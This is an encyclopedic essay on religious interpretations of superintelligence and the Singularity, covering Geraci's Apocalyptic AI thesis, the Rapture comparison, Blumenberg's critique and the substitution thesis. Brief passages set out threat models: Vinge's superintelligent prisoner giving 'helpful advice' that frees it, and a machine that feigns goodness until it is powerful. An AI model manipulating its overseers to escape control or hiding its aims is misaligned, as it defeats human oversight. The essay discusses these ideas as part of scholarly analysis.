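# Superintelligence as religious fear and religious hope: where public feeling about AI comes from

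## What superintelligence, the Singularity and religion mean here

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Mathematicians, engineers and science-fiction writers have predicted its arrival for about sixty years. Some people expect it to end disease, ageing and even death, others expect it to end humanity, and a fair number think either could happen. Religions have long promised eternal life and warned of the end of the world, so many scholars, journalists and critics of the technology industry describe belief in superintelligence as a religion.

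People in this argument often misunderstand each other because "Singularity", "apocalypse" and "religion" each have more than one meaning. "Superintelligence" has also had two meanings since September 2026.

### Superintelligence and related terms

Most writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. According to Wikipedia, he defines it as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Fritz doesn't qualify because it can only play chess, though it plays far better than nearly all humans. The definition doesn't require a machine to be conscious or to have a body.

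The Singularity is the predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The term comes from mathematics and physics, where it marks a place, such as the centre of a black hole, at which the usual equations break down. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction novelist and mathematician at San Diego State University, did most to attach it to AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. He reasoned that humans invent things faster than evolution does because they can try out possibilities in their heads. A mind that did this much faster would speed up invention again, and could invent a better mind. Beyond that point, nobody's models of the future would hold. Vinge was therefore claiming both that machines will overtake humans and that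 we can know little about what follows, and a person can accept either claim without the other.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims can recover. Car theft harms one person, who can recover, while genocide permanently destroys one people. An existential disaster is both global and permanent, so the world wars do not qualify, because humanity recovered from them. In his rough ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly die out, Bostrom put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, below nuclear war. His example was a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. He left "various religious doomsday scenarios" off the list as too unlikely.

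Transhumanism is the movement to overcome ageing, death and other human limits through technology. Its main organisation, Humanity+, sets out the aims in *What is Transhumanism?*, a long FAQ that members began writing in 1998. Many transhumanists hope to become "posthuman", so far beyond present human abilities that the word "human" no longer clearly fits. Bostrom's *What Is Transhumanism?* describes the possibilities as "ranging from unlimited bliss to the extinction of intelligent life". He helped to found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and the movement's hopes shaped his account of risk. His 2002 scheme counts it as an existential disaster if humanity survives but permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. Someone who reasons this way has strong motives both to build superintelligence and to fear it, which is one reason the hope and the fear often occur in the same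 person.

### How the idea developed, 1951 to 2023

Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, expected machines to take over. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012), quotes his 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good explained how machines might come to far surpass human intelligence. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The paper is famous for arguing that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence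 far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

Vinge quoted this passage nearly thirty years later and objected that it was too calm. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

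In between, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, added the idea of immortality. In *Mind Children* (1988) he forecast that machines would succeed humans, and he suggested that people might join them by copying their minds into computers, a procedure now known as mind uploading. He called the resulting world "postbiological" or even "supernatural".

Vinge's 1993 paper was darker. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and he doubted that anyone could contain it. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that also set the prisoner free. He thought strict built-in rules would fail too, because they would make the machine less capable and competitors would build the unrestricted version. He listed physical extinction as one possible result and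 added that it might not be the most frightening.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, wrote a bestseller about the Singularity, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which put the date at 2045. Vinge, whose term he used, could not see past the event, but Kurzweil described in detail what would follow: people merge with their machines, live as long as they like, and spread intelligence outward until the universe "wakes up". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, credit Moravec and Kurzweil above all others with giving the idea its popular form.

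In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the fate of humans could come to depend on machines, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He argued that catastrophe was likely unless people solved the problem of control beforehand, and that their one advantage was that they move first.

Before 2023, the fear that AI could cause human extinction was mostly limited to philosophers, novelists and a few small institutes. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems. More than 33,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, according to *AI apocalypse?*, an Associated Press report on religious language in Silicon Valley (Fauria, 2025). Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the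 risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology who had just left Google, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced systems.

### AI in December 2026, and a new official word

The best AI systems now outdo most specialists at some kinds of mental work, including much of mathematics and programming, and can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nobody has yet shown a system that beats the best humans at nearly everything, so superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is still a forecast, though many people in the industry and in politics now treat it as near. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that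 superintelligence is coming soon and that humanity could hardly expect to control a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to ban superintelligence.

The word "superintelligence" has also acquired a second meaning. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* contains the order's full text. Trump said the new term better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. But he defined it by pointing to the existing definition in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations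 or decisions in pursuit of goals that humans set, including an email spam filter.

The order has little legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute, places no duty on private companies and carries no penalty. It did give the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. Trump went further in public and called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told his state's agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu, also of California, wants Congress to reserve the new term for models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, objected that the new term exaggerates what present systems can do, according to The Week's *‘Artificial’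 or ‘super’?*.

An American official who praises "Super Intelligence" may therefore be talking about weather forecasting software. But in the debate over AI and religion, "superintelligence", written as one word, keeps its older meaning of machines that surpass everyone.

### Apocalypse, eschatology and millenarianism

For scholars of religion, an apocalypse is, strictly speaking, a text in which God unveils what is hidden, as Geraci and Robinson note. The word comes from the Greek *apokalypsis*, "revelation", and the best-known example is the Book of Revelation, at the end of the Christian Bible. By extension, an apocalypse is also the kind of story such texts tell, in which a corrupt world soon ends and a perfected one replaces it. In everyday English, the word means a catastrophe that ends the world.

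Ancient readers took comfort from apocalyptic stories. Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature at the University of Naples L'Orientale, told Fauria that in the ancient world "apocalyptic is not negative". Persecuted Jews and Christians found in these stories a promise that their suffering would end and God would put the world right. Kurzweil's optimistic prediction for 2045 is therefore closer to an apocalypse in the scholarly sense than a prediction that machines will kill everyone, because extinction leaves no perfected world for anyone to live in.

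Eschatology is the broader term and covers any doctrine about the end of history and the final fate of humanity. In some eschatologies the end is very far off or the world improves gradually, so an eschatology need not be apocalyptic.

Millenarianism is the expectation that a total transformation will soon bring a long age of peace and plenty on earth. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, which precedes the final destruction of the old world and the arrival of the New Jerusalem. Millenarian groups usually expect to see the change for themselves. The Panacea Society, which Geraci and Robinson describe, began in the English town of Bedford in 1919, when Mabel Barltrop and three followers declared her to be the daughter of God. Her converts, mostly wealthy single women and widows, bought houses nearby because they believed Bedford was the site of the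 Garden of Eden. They campaigned for England's bishops to open a sealed box of prophecies by an earlier visionary, Joanna Southcott, and they posted free squares of linen to thousands of people who hoped that water infused with the cloth would heal them. The last member died in 2012, still waiting for Jesus to return. The Society's money then paid for a research centre on apocalyptic movements, and in April 2018 scholars met on the Society's lawn in Bedford to discuss artificial intelligence.

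### Two ways to define religion

Whether belief in the Singularity is a religion depends partly on the definition of religion. Scholars have never agreed on one, but their definitions fall into two broad groups.

A substantive definition identifies religion by what people believe. The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor proposed the classic one, belief in spiritual beings, and later scholars have widened it to include gods and the supernatural generally. A functional definition identifies religion by what it does for people, such as giving their lives meaning, binding them into a community and helping them face death. The American sociologist J. Milton Yinger described religion as the beliefs and practices with which a group struggles with the ultimate problems of human life. Substantive definitions fit poorly with forms of Buddhism in which gods hardly matter, while functional definitions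 can be so broad that they include nationalism, political parties and devoted football supporters.

Whether belief in the Singularity counts as a religion can depend on how religion is defined. An engineer might be certain that there is no God, soul or heaven, and expect the Singularity by 2045. She has paid a company to freeze her body if she dies before then, in the hope that later technology will revive her, and she chose her career to help bring the Singularity about sooner. Most of her friends share her expectations, and they meet every week to talk about them. She has no religion under a substantive definition, which requires belief in something supernatural, but she has one under a functional definition, because her belief gives her a purpose, a community and an answer to death.

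Real transhumanists disagree about cases like hers. When Fauria asked Kurzweil whether he considers AI to be his religion, he eventually conceded that he does, because his view of the future affects how he feels about being alive and what he chooses to do. Humanity+ flatly denies that transhumanism is a religion, on the grounds that it cannot tell anyone whom to marry or how to live. Both answers are functional, so Kurzweil and Humanity+ seem to disagree less about the meaning of "religion" than about how much transhumanism does for its believers. Evidence could help with that disagreement.

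The substantive test is also hard to apply cleanly. Moravec himself used the word "supernatural", Kurzweil has likened the final universal intelligence to God, and Vinge ended his 1993 paper with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it passes beyond human comprehension. A machine that engineers built and that obeys the laws of physics is not supernatural in Tylor's sense, however clever it is. But someone who expects such a machine to know nearly everything and abolish death differs from an ordinary unbeliever. Geraci and Robinson readily take the functional view that anyone who promotes a transcendent future of immortal minds in machines is already doing "religious work".

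### The explanations on offer

Writers who have asked where the hope and the fear come from give several answers.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and technology, traces ideas about superintelligence and the Singularity to Jewish and Christian stories about the end of the world, which popular science writers retold with computers in place of God.

According to the substitution thesis, people who have lost or never had a religion adopt other beliefs that serve the same purpose, such as beliefs about superintelligence.

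Another group of critics looks to films, headlines and the AI companies, which have an interest in making their products sound almost divine.

Religious believers judge superintelligence by their own standards, and many see the pursuit of it as giving in to an old temptation to make an idol or play God.

Finally, some people reject the whole line of inquiry, on the grounds that a prediction can resemble a religious prophecy and still be true.

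## The view that the Singularity is a Christian apocalypse in technical language

Robert Geraci developed the best-known version of this view between 2006 and 2010, while he taught religious studies at Manhattan College. He compared popular books on robotics, above all those by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He concluded that the two men had kept the old story but replaced God with technology. He used the term "Apocalyptic AI" for popular science that promises salvation through intelligent machines and mind uploading, not for AI research as a whole. Geraci says that hopes of living forever in a computer have little to do with building a firefighting robot.

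### Geraci's three elements

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected God to transform them so they could live there in purified bodies.

His examples include the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul, and three Jewish works that most Bibles leave out: 1 Enoch, 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra. The writers saw good people suffer while evil ruled. They taught that God would soon defeat evil and set up a kingdom free of it, and that nothing could prevent this because God had already planned it. Sinful humans could not enter the kingdom as they were, so God would give them glorified bodies like those of angels.

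In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) looked for each element in the work of Moravec and Kurzweil. In their books, alienation comes from having a body. Humans learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and for Moravec the worst thing about a person's death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". The robotics books also treat the mind as valuable and the body as holding it back, which Geraci finds similar to the ancient writers' division of the world into good and evil.

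In this story, technology brings about the new world. Kurzweil starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He treats it as one case of a wider "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which each advance in living things or machines provides better means of making the next, so progress keeps speeding up. On this account, machine intelligence is bound to overtake human intelligence soon. Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher whom Geraci discusses, suggests that the laws of physics may lead to supremely intelligent machines. This certainty takes the place of God's plan, since history moves towards one end whatever anyone does.

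In Moravec's and Kurzweil's accounts, people enter the new world by uploading their minds, and the copy is the same person. Uploaded minds would use robot bodies at first and later do without them, because Kurzweil wrote that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". Uploaded minds could not die as long as copies remained.

Both men also expect the dead to return. They argue that with enough computing power, future minds could simulate dead people so accurately that the replicas would be as good as the originals. Kurzweil speculated in an interview with *Rolling Stone* about using technology to bring back his own father.

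Geraci and Robinson also see a parallel in the order of events. Revelation has two stages, Christ's thousand-year reign and then the New Jerusalem, and so does the future Moravec describes. First, robots do all the work and let humans live in a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden. Later, machine minds spread across the universe and replace biological life.

The strongest parallel between the Singularity and the Christian apocalypse is the return of the dead. Anyone might want a longer life or a cleverer machine, but nothing in the growth of computing power suggests that engineers should raise the dead, whereas resurrection is a central hope of both Judaism and Christianity. Still, a son who misses his father might arrive at the idea of resurrection without scripture.

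Not every author in the group fits the apocalyptic pattern. Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics researcher, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies, so his vision of the future does not include purified ones. Geraci does not accuse these writers of hiding anything. Nearly all of them reject the God of the Bible, but Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion.

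Geraci also tried to show how far the ideas had spread. In a survey he ran through robotics websites, 30 percent of enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and a congressional committee discussed the Singularity in a 2007 report. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate course at Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded in California. But people who read the books did not necessarily believe them. Many people at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, told Geraci that they had never discussed the claims. When the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity in 2008, most of its contributors thought the event very distant or impossible.

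### The "rapture of the nerds"

Many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, when Christ will lift living believers into the sky before terrible suffering begins on earth. The preacher John Darby began to spread the idea in the 1830s. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), a novel by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow, credits MacLeod with the first use of the phrase and describes it as dismissive and ironic. Stross and Doctorow adapted the phrase for their title.

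Enthusiasts themselves joked about the likeness to the Rapture years before Geraci published his theory. The business magazine Red Herring (1999) reported that the Extropians, a mostly libertarian group of transhumanists based in California, spoke of "the technorapture", which they expected by the 2030s. Kurzweil put a picture of himself as a street prophet of doom in *The Singularity Is Near*.

In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012) of Pittsburgh Theological Seminary compared Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, whose bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) gave millions of readers a timetable for the end of the world. Jesus had said that "this generation" would not pass away before the final events took place. Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the rebirth of Israel in 1948, and concluded that these events could happen within about forty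 years of that date.

In Lindsey's account, seven years of tribulation follow the Rapture. The Antichrist, a ruler who claims to be God, brings peace and then nuclear war. Christ returns and reigns for a thousand years. Some people rebel, and Christ finally pulls apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassembles them as a new heaven and earth.

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The Singularity comes at the end of the fifth, when human and machine intelligence have merged. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe, reorganising matter to compute as efficiently as possible. Kurzweil also mentions a proposal by the futurist John Smart that civilisations at this stage might create a new universe and leave this one, a departure that reminded Cole-Turner of the Rapture.

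Cole-Turner found that Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect great changes within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. But Kurzweil thinks technology will save humanity, while Lindsey thinks it will only make humanity's troubles worse. Lindsey's God exists from the beginning and directs events, while Kurzweil's godlike intelligence appears only at the end, as a product of events. Kurzweil's account also has no Satan, and Cole-Turner thought his confidence closer to that of Rob Bell, a gentler evangelical author who wrote *Love Wins*, a book on heaven and hell.

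Lindsey's forty years ended in 1988. Cole-Turner notes that the first Christians also expected the resurrection of the dead within a few decades, and that later generations kept their faith but changed when they expected it to happen. He leaves open whether people who believe in the Singularity would do the same. Something similar has already happened once, since people still make I. J. Good's argument even though his forecast for 2000 failed. But ordinary forecasters revise their dates too, so a revised date is not enough to show that a belief is religious.

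### Revelation, Kurzweil's future and human extinction

Kurzweil is an optimist, but others expect AI to kill everyone. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, argues that their fears follow the same ancient plot, which has six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a threat to all humanity, a rescue and a utopia. The superintelligence resembles the Antichrist because it might deceive people by pretending to be good until it had enough power. Mass unemployment corresponds to the tribulation. The rescuers are the few researchers who manage to align the machine with human values.

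The last stage is a problem because Thelot fills it with the abundance that an aligned superintelligence could bring, which is an alternative to the feared disaster. The table below therefore puts the hopeful and fatal futures in separate columns.

| | Book of Revelation | Kurzweil's future | Extinction scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Satan and a brutal empire persecute the faithful | Human bodies and brains are slow, forgetful and mortal | Companies are building machines that they may be unable to control |
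| Basis for the forecast | A vision that God sends to a man named John | Trends in computing and other technology | Arguments about how a machine smarter than people would pursue its goals |
| Date | "Soon" | 2045 | Uncertain, perhaps within years or decades |
| Can people prevent it? | No | Hardly, since the trend has continued through wars and depressions | Yes, by learning to control the machine or by not building it |
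| Suffering beforehand | War, famine, plague and the rule of a "beast" | None necessary | Perhaps job losses and disorder, perhaps no warning |
| The enemy | Satan and the beast | Death | The machine, which need not hate anyone |
| The dead | God raises and judges them | Future minds simulate them | They stay dead |
| Who is saved | Everyone whose name is in the "book of life" | People who merge with machines, and possibly the rest | Nobody |
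| New bodies | People no longer die or feel pain | Artificial or virtual bodies that people can change at will | None |
| The final state | A new heaven and earth, where God lives among people | A universe full of intelligence that began with humans | A world without people, which the machine uses for its own goals |

Kurzweil's future most resembles Revelation in its complaint about the present, its certainty and its ending. It lacks the drama in between, since it has no persecutor and no last judgment. The AI extinction scenario has a powerful, deceitful adversary and a catastrophe, but it lacks Revelation's ending.

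In biblical stories of destruction, God spares some people, such as Noah and his family in the Flood and the faithful in Revelation. In an AI extinction scenario, everyone dies, including the people who gave the warning. A longing for salvation may help explain Kurzweil's view, but it can't by itself explain why someone would expect a future in which nobody is saved.

The warnings also allow for a different outcome. In the Hebrew Bible, the prophet Jonah announces that God will destroy the city of Nineveh, the people repent, and God spares it. People who warn of extinction likewise want their warnings to lead to changes that prevent it. Their warnings are more like Jonah's than like John's in Revelation, where the final events are settled.

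Defenders of Geraci's view can answer that many people who fear superintelligence also expect wonders from it if it goes well, so their complete story has a heaven as well as a hell. This is true, and it brings the story closer to Revelation. But God judges people one by one in Revelation, while a superintelligence would probably save or destroy everyone together.

James Hughes, a sociologist who once directed the World Transhumanist Association, finds a separation of the saved from the lost in some of these writings. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) says that most believers in the Singularity expect to be among the lucky few who merge with the machines. He calls this a "Left Behind" expectation, after the bestselling novels about people who miss the Rapture. His clearest example is Moravec, who warned that beings that fail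 to keep up with their neighbours are likely to be "eaten", and that this may happen to humans who stay too long on "slow Earth". Because Moravec's future includes both salvation and destruction, it matches Revelation much better than total extinction does.

The other answer is based on a shared feeling instead of a shared plot. In *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, Geraci (2007) observed that science fiction characters feel both fear and attraction toward intelligent machines. He compared this with the German theologian Rudolf Otto's account of the holy as something that terrifies and fascinates people. This comparison fits the fear of AI better than Revelation does, because it doesn't require a happy ending. It is also much less specific, because people feel the same mixture about high cliffs and large predators.

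Hughes had his own explanation for the extinction warnings. An earlier essay of his, whose abstract appears in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), sorted expectations about technology into the historic types of millennialism and argued that each type leads people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risk. He put Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, in the "messianic" type. At the time, Yudkowsky's institute hoped to build a friendly superintelligence that would protect humanity from dangerous ones, and Hughes called this magical thinking. His description fit the institute's aims, but Yudkowsky later gave up the plan and, still fearing superintelligence, began to call for a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development.

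### How the old story could have reached engineers

The case so far rests on similarity, but historians of technology have also tried to show a line of descent. David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), argued that Christians in western Europe began in the Middle Ages to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost in Eden and to prepare for Christ's return. An important figure in his history is Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Italian monk who divided history into an age of the Father, an age of the Son and a coming age of the Holy Spirit, and so taught Christians to expect a better age on earth. Noble traced the religious motive through early modern science to space flight, genetic engineering and AI. His thesis supports Geraci's by linking the Bible to the computer through some eight centuries of inventors.

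Hughes starts his account of technological utopias with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* of 1626. Bacon imagined an island whose scientists worked on "the prolongation of life", restoring youth and making new species. In the following century the French philosopher Condorcet, Benjamin Franklin and the English radical William Godwin all proposed that reason would eventually conquer death. Denis Diderot suggested in 1769 that someone might take a brain apart and later put it back together, and that sophisticated machines might have minds. In the 1920s two British Marxist scientists, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, took up the theme. Haldane expected people to choose their own genetic traits, and Bernal imagined humans colonising space with their brains linked to machines.

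But Hughes does not think that the hope is uniquely Christian. In the Mesopotamian *Epic of Gilgamesh*, one of the oldest surviving stories, a king seeks immortality and fails to find it. A Buddhist scripture foretells a righteous kingdom without war or want, in which people live for 80,000 years. If people in many cultures have dreamed of long life in a perfect society, then Moravec and Kurzweil could have had the dream without the Bible. Christianity better explains why they expect a single, total and imminent change, since that expectation is typical of the Jewish and Christian texts that Geraci studied. Geraci also finds evidence of cultural influence in Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto ideas have encouraged a different attitude to robots.

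Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought at Arizona State University, argues in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012) that transhumanists restate religious hopes in secular language while crediting technology with the power to save. She sees the transhumanists who want to improve human bodies now as straightforwardly secular, but considers the thinking of those who look forward to immortality in computers apocalyptic. She also notes that in the ancient apocalyptic texts God wins the final victory over evil, whereas in Kurzweil's version evolution takes God's place and humans make themselves godlike.

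She finds religious language at the start of the movement. Julian Huxley, the British biologist who gave transhumanism its name, published *Religion Without Revelation* in 1927. He believed that humanity should take charge of its own evolution, and he openly used words such as "destiny" and "the sacred".

An even closer parallel is Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who inspired several pioneers of Russian space travel. He taught that Christians should unite to raise all the dead by scientific means and then govern the universe. Fedorov did turn the resurrection into a technical project, but Tirosh-Samuelson concedes that Kurzweil may not have known the details of his theology, so even this parallel does not prove that Kurzweil's ideas came from Christianity.

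She also overstates the American evidence. She cites Cole-Turner for the claim that evangelicals are optimistic about technology and expect it to transform nature, but Cole-Turner reports that Lindsey blamed technology for making human evil more destructive and expected God alone to transform the world.

### Löwith, Blumenberg and the problem of proof

Philosophers had argued over the same problem long before anyone wrote about Apocalyptic AI. As Hughes points out, the claim that the modern idea of progress is a secular version of Christian hope was already familiar in the 1930s. Karl Löwith, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis, gave it its most famous form in *Meaning in History* (1949). He argued that the ancient Greeks saw history as a cycle and did not ask where it was heading, while Jews and Christians taught people to think of it as a single course towards a final fulfilment.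 In his account, Hegel and Marx kept the idea of a final fulfilment but removed God from it, which is why he read Marx's working class as a successor to the chosen people of the Bible.

Kurzweil could easily be added to Löwith's list. He describes a universe that becomes conscious of itself through human inventions. Tirosh-Samuelson draws on the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who traces this idea to Hegel. Hegel had trained in a Lutheran seminary and described history as the process by which a divine spirit becomes fully conscious of itself through humanity.

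Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, attacked Löwith's argument in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He objected that Christian hope and modern progress have different structures, since Christians expect God to break into history from outside and end it, while people who believe in progress project forwards what is already happening. Blumenberg also argued that the idea of progress had origins of its own. Astronomers learned that they needed observations from many generations, and so came to see knowledge as growing over time. Seventeenth-century writers came to doubt that the ancients would always be their superiors. He insisted that anyone who claims a modern idea is really a Christian one has to identify what passed from one to the other and show that it did.

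Blumenberg explained the likeness by arguing that Christianity had accustomed Europeans to ask what history as a whole was for. When they stopped accepting the Christian answer, they kept asking the question and answered it with the idea of progress, which had begun as a more modest idea about how knowledge grows. He called this "reoccupation", meaning that a new idea takes over a position an old one has left empty.

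Blumenberg's account fits the Singularity well. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not draw on the Bible, and Kurzweil's graphs of computing power project existing trends into the future, as Blumenberg said believers in progress do. Hughes says that most believers in the Singularity angrily reject comparisons with religion and insist that they rely only on scientific extrapolation. But Kurzweil also says that the "destiny of the universe" is to fill up with intelligence, which neither the argument nor the graphs imply. He is answering the old religious question about the purpose of everything.

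One feature of the Singularity does support Löwith's view. The Singularity is a sudden break after which the old rules no longer hold, which makes it much more like an apocalypse than ordinary, gradual progress is. The wording can also sound biblical. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that the change might come "in the blink of an eye". Paul had told the Christians of Corinth that God would change them "in the twinkling of an eye". But people use both phrases about anything quick, so the similarity proves little.

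Geraci's argument falls short of Blumenberg's standard. He admits that nobody could have predicted from studying ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots. He thinks that in hindsight the desire clearly comes from the apocalyptic tradition, but many connections look clear in hindsight. The inheritance is easiest to show for writers who acknowledge it. John Smart, for example, often compares his forecast of a "Global Brain" with the work of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who expected human minds to join together and finally unite with God. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the evidence is mainly that their ideas resemble the Christian apocalypse and that they grew up among people who knew that story. This makes some influence likely but doesn't show how much of their thinking it explains.

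### The objection that Geraci leaves out race

Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University in Britain, accepts much of Geraci's argument but objects that it neglects race. Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, found only two references to race in the works by Geraci that he consulted. Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns", and Ali asks whom the word "our" includes. The people who promote Apocalyptic AI are mostly white men from Europe and North America, and Ali complains that Geraci treats their experience as if it were everyone's. Ali also objects that Geraci discusses the wish to escape the human body for a purified one without considering colour, although skin is one of the main features by which people assign race.

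Ali also thinks that Geraci neglects Islam. Joachim of Fiore identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who captured Jerusalem in 1187, with the Antichrist. Christopher Columbus held views derived from Joachim's and saw himself as a messianic figure who would help take Jerusalem back from the Muslims. Noble's book includes both facts, and Geraci cites it on the use of technology in the war against the Antichrist, but he does not mention who the Antichrist was supposed to be. Ali thinks this omission changes the meaning of the tradition. Medieval Christians combined their hope of salvation with war against Muslims, and Columbus carried this combination to the Americas, where Europeans built an empire that ranked people by race.

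Ali's boldest claim is that talk of a transhuman future and of existential risk is partly a response to "White Crisis", the anxiety white people feel when others challenge their dominance. Europeans once ranked themselves above people they regarded as less than human. Ali suggests that, now that others have contested this ranking, the privileged are trying to preserve it by becoming more than human. He calls the pattern "algorithmic racism" because the ranking recurs in new forms, like a step that a computer program repeats.

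The charge of omission is fair. Geraci and Robinson published Ali's essay in the journal issue they introduced, and they agreed that Geraci's analysis "misses the history and politics of race and colonialism". Ali has less evidence for his claim about the present. He shows that the movement is largely white and that earlier Europeans mixed apocalypse with conquest. But the movement's membership could reflect who has worked in American and British computing, and Ali quotes little from transhumanists that shows the anxiety he describes.

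Geraci's later work has moved closer to Ali's concerns. In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) considers how people should receive artificial general intelligence (a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) if anyone ever builds it. He argues that humanity would first have to give up the self-serving methods of imperial domination.

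## The view that faith in technology replaces lost religion

Geraci's history suggests where an engineer could have found a story about resurrection and a perfected world, but it doesn't explain why someone who rejects God would want such a story. According to the substitution thesis, the motive is that people without a religion still have the needs that religion meets.

### How the replacement would work

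Suppose someone leaves a church. She still has to die and still wants to know what her life is for, but she no longer sees the same people every week or has a cause that makes her daily choices seem to matter. Then she comes across people who expect superintelligence. They talk about ending ageing, copying minds into computers and freezing the dead for later revival (cryonics). They think the next few decades will decide the fate of humanity, so they believe anyone who helps has a part in the most important event in history. They have forums and meetings, and their cause, like saving souls, makes most others look small.

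The replacement thesis is about motives, so it doesn't depend on Geraci's claim about where the story of superintelligence came from. Someone who never had a religion could learn the plot of Revelation from novels, and someone who lost their religion could replace it with a political party or a choir rather than technology.

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas, grew up as an evangelical Christian, left the faith and embraced transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* In the early 2010s Torres wrote about AI and the future of civilisation alongside some of the best-known transhumanists. Torres later turned against the movement and now uses the term "ardent apostate" for someone in that position. Torres's account is good evidence that faith in technology can replace lost religion,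 but weaker evidence that this is common, because people who came to transhumanism by another route have no reason to write about replacing a lost faith. Torres also gave this account after rejecting both Christianity and transhumanism, and may remember them as more alike than they seemed at the time.

In a 2025 interview with Fauria for the Associated Press, Geraci made the broader claim that the technology industry talks about AI as if it were divine partly because the industry lacks religion. Its reputation is so secular that the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* built an episode around "outing" a colleague as a Christian. Humans are "deeply, profoundly, inherently religious", Geraci said, and AI may attract people who have already put aside the ordinary ways of finding transcendence and meaning.

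Torres's account fits only people who, like Torres, had a religion and lost it. If Geraci is right that everyone is religious by nature, then people who never had a religion must also be looking for one, even those whose grandparents were already atheists.

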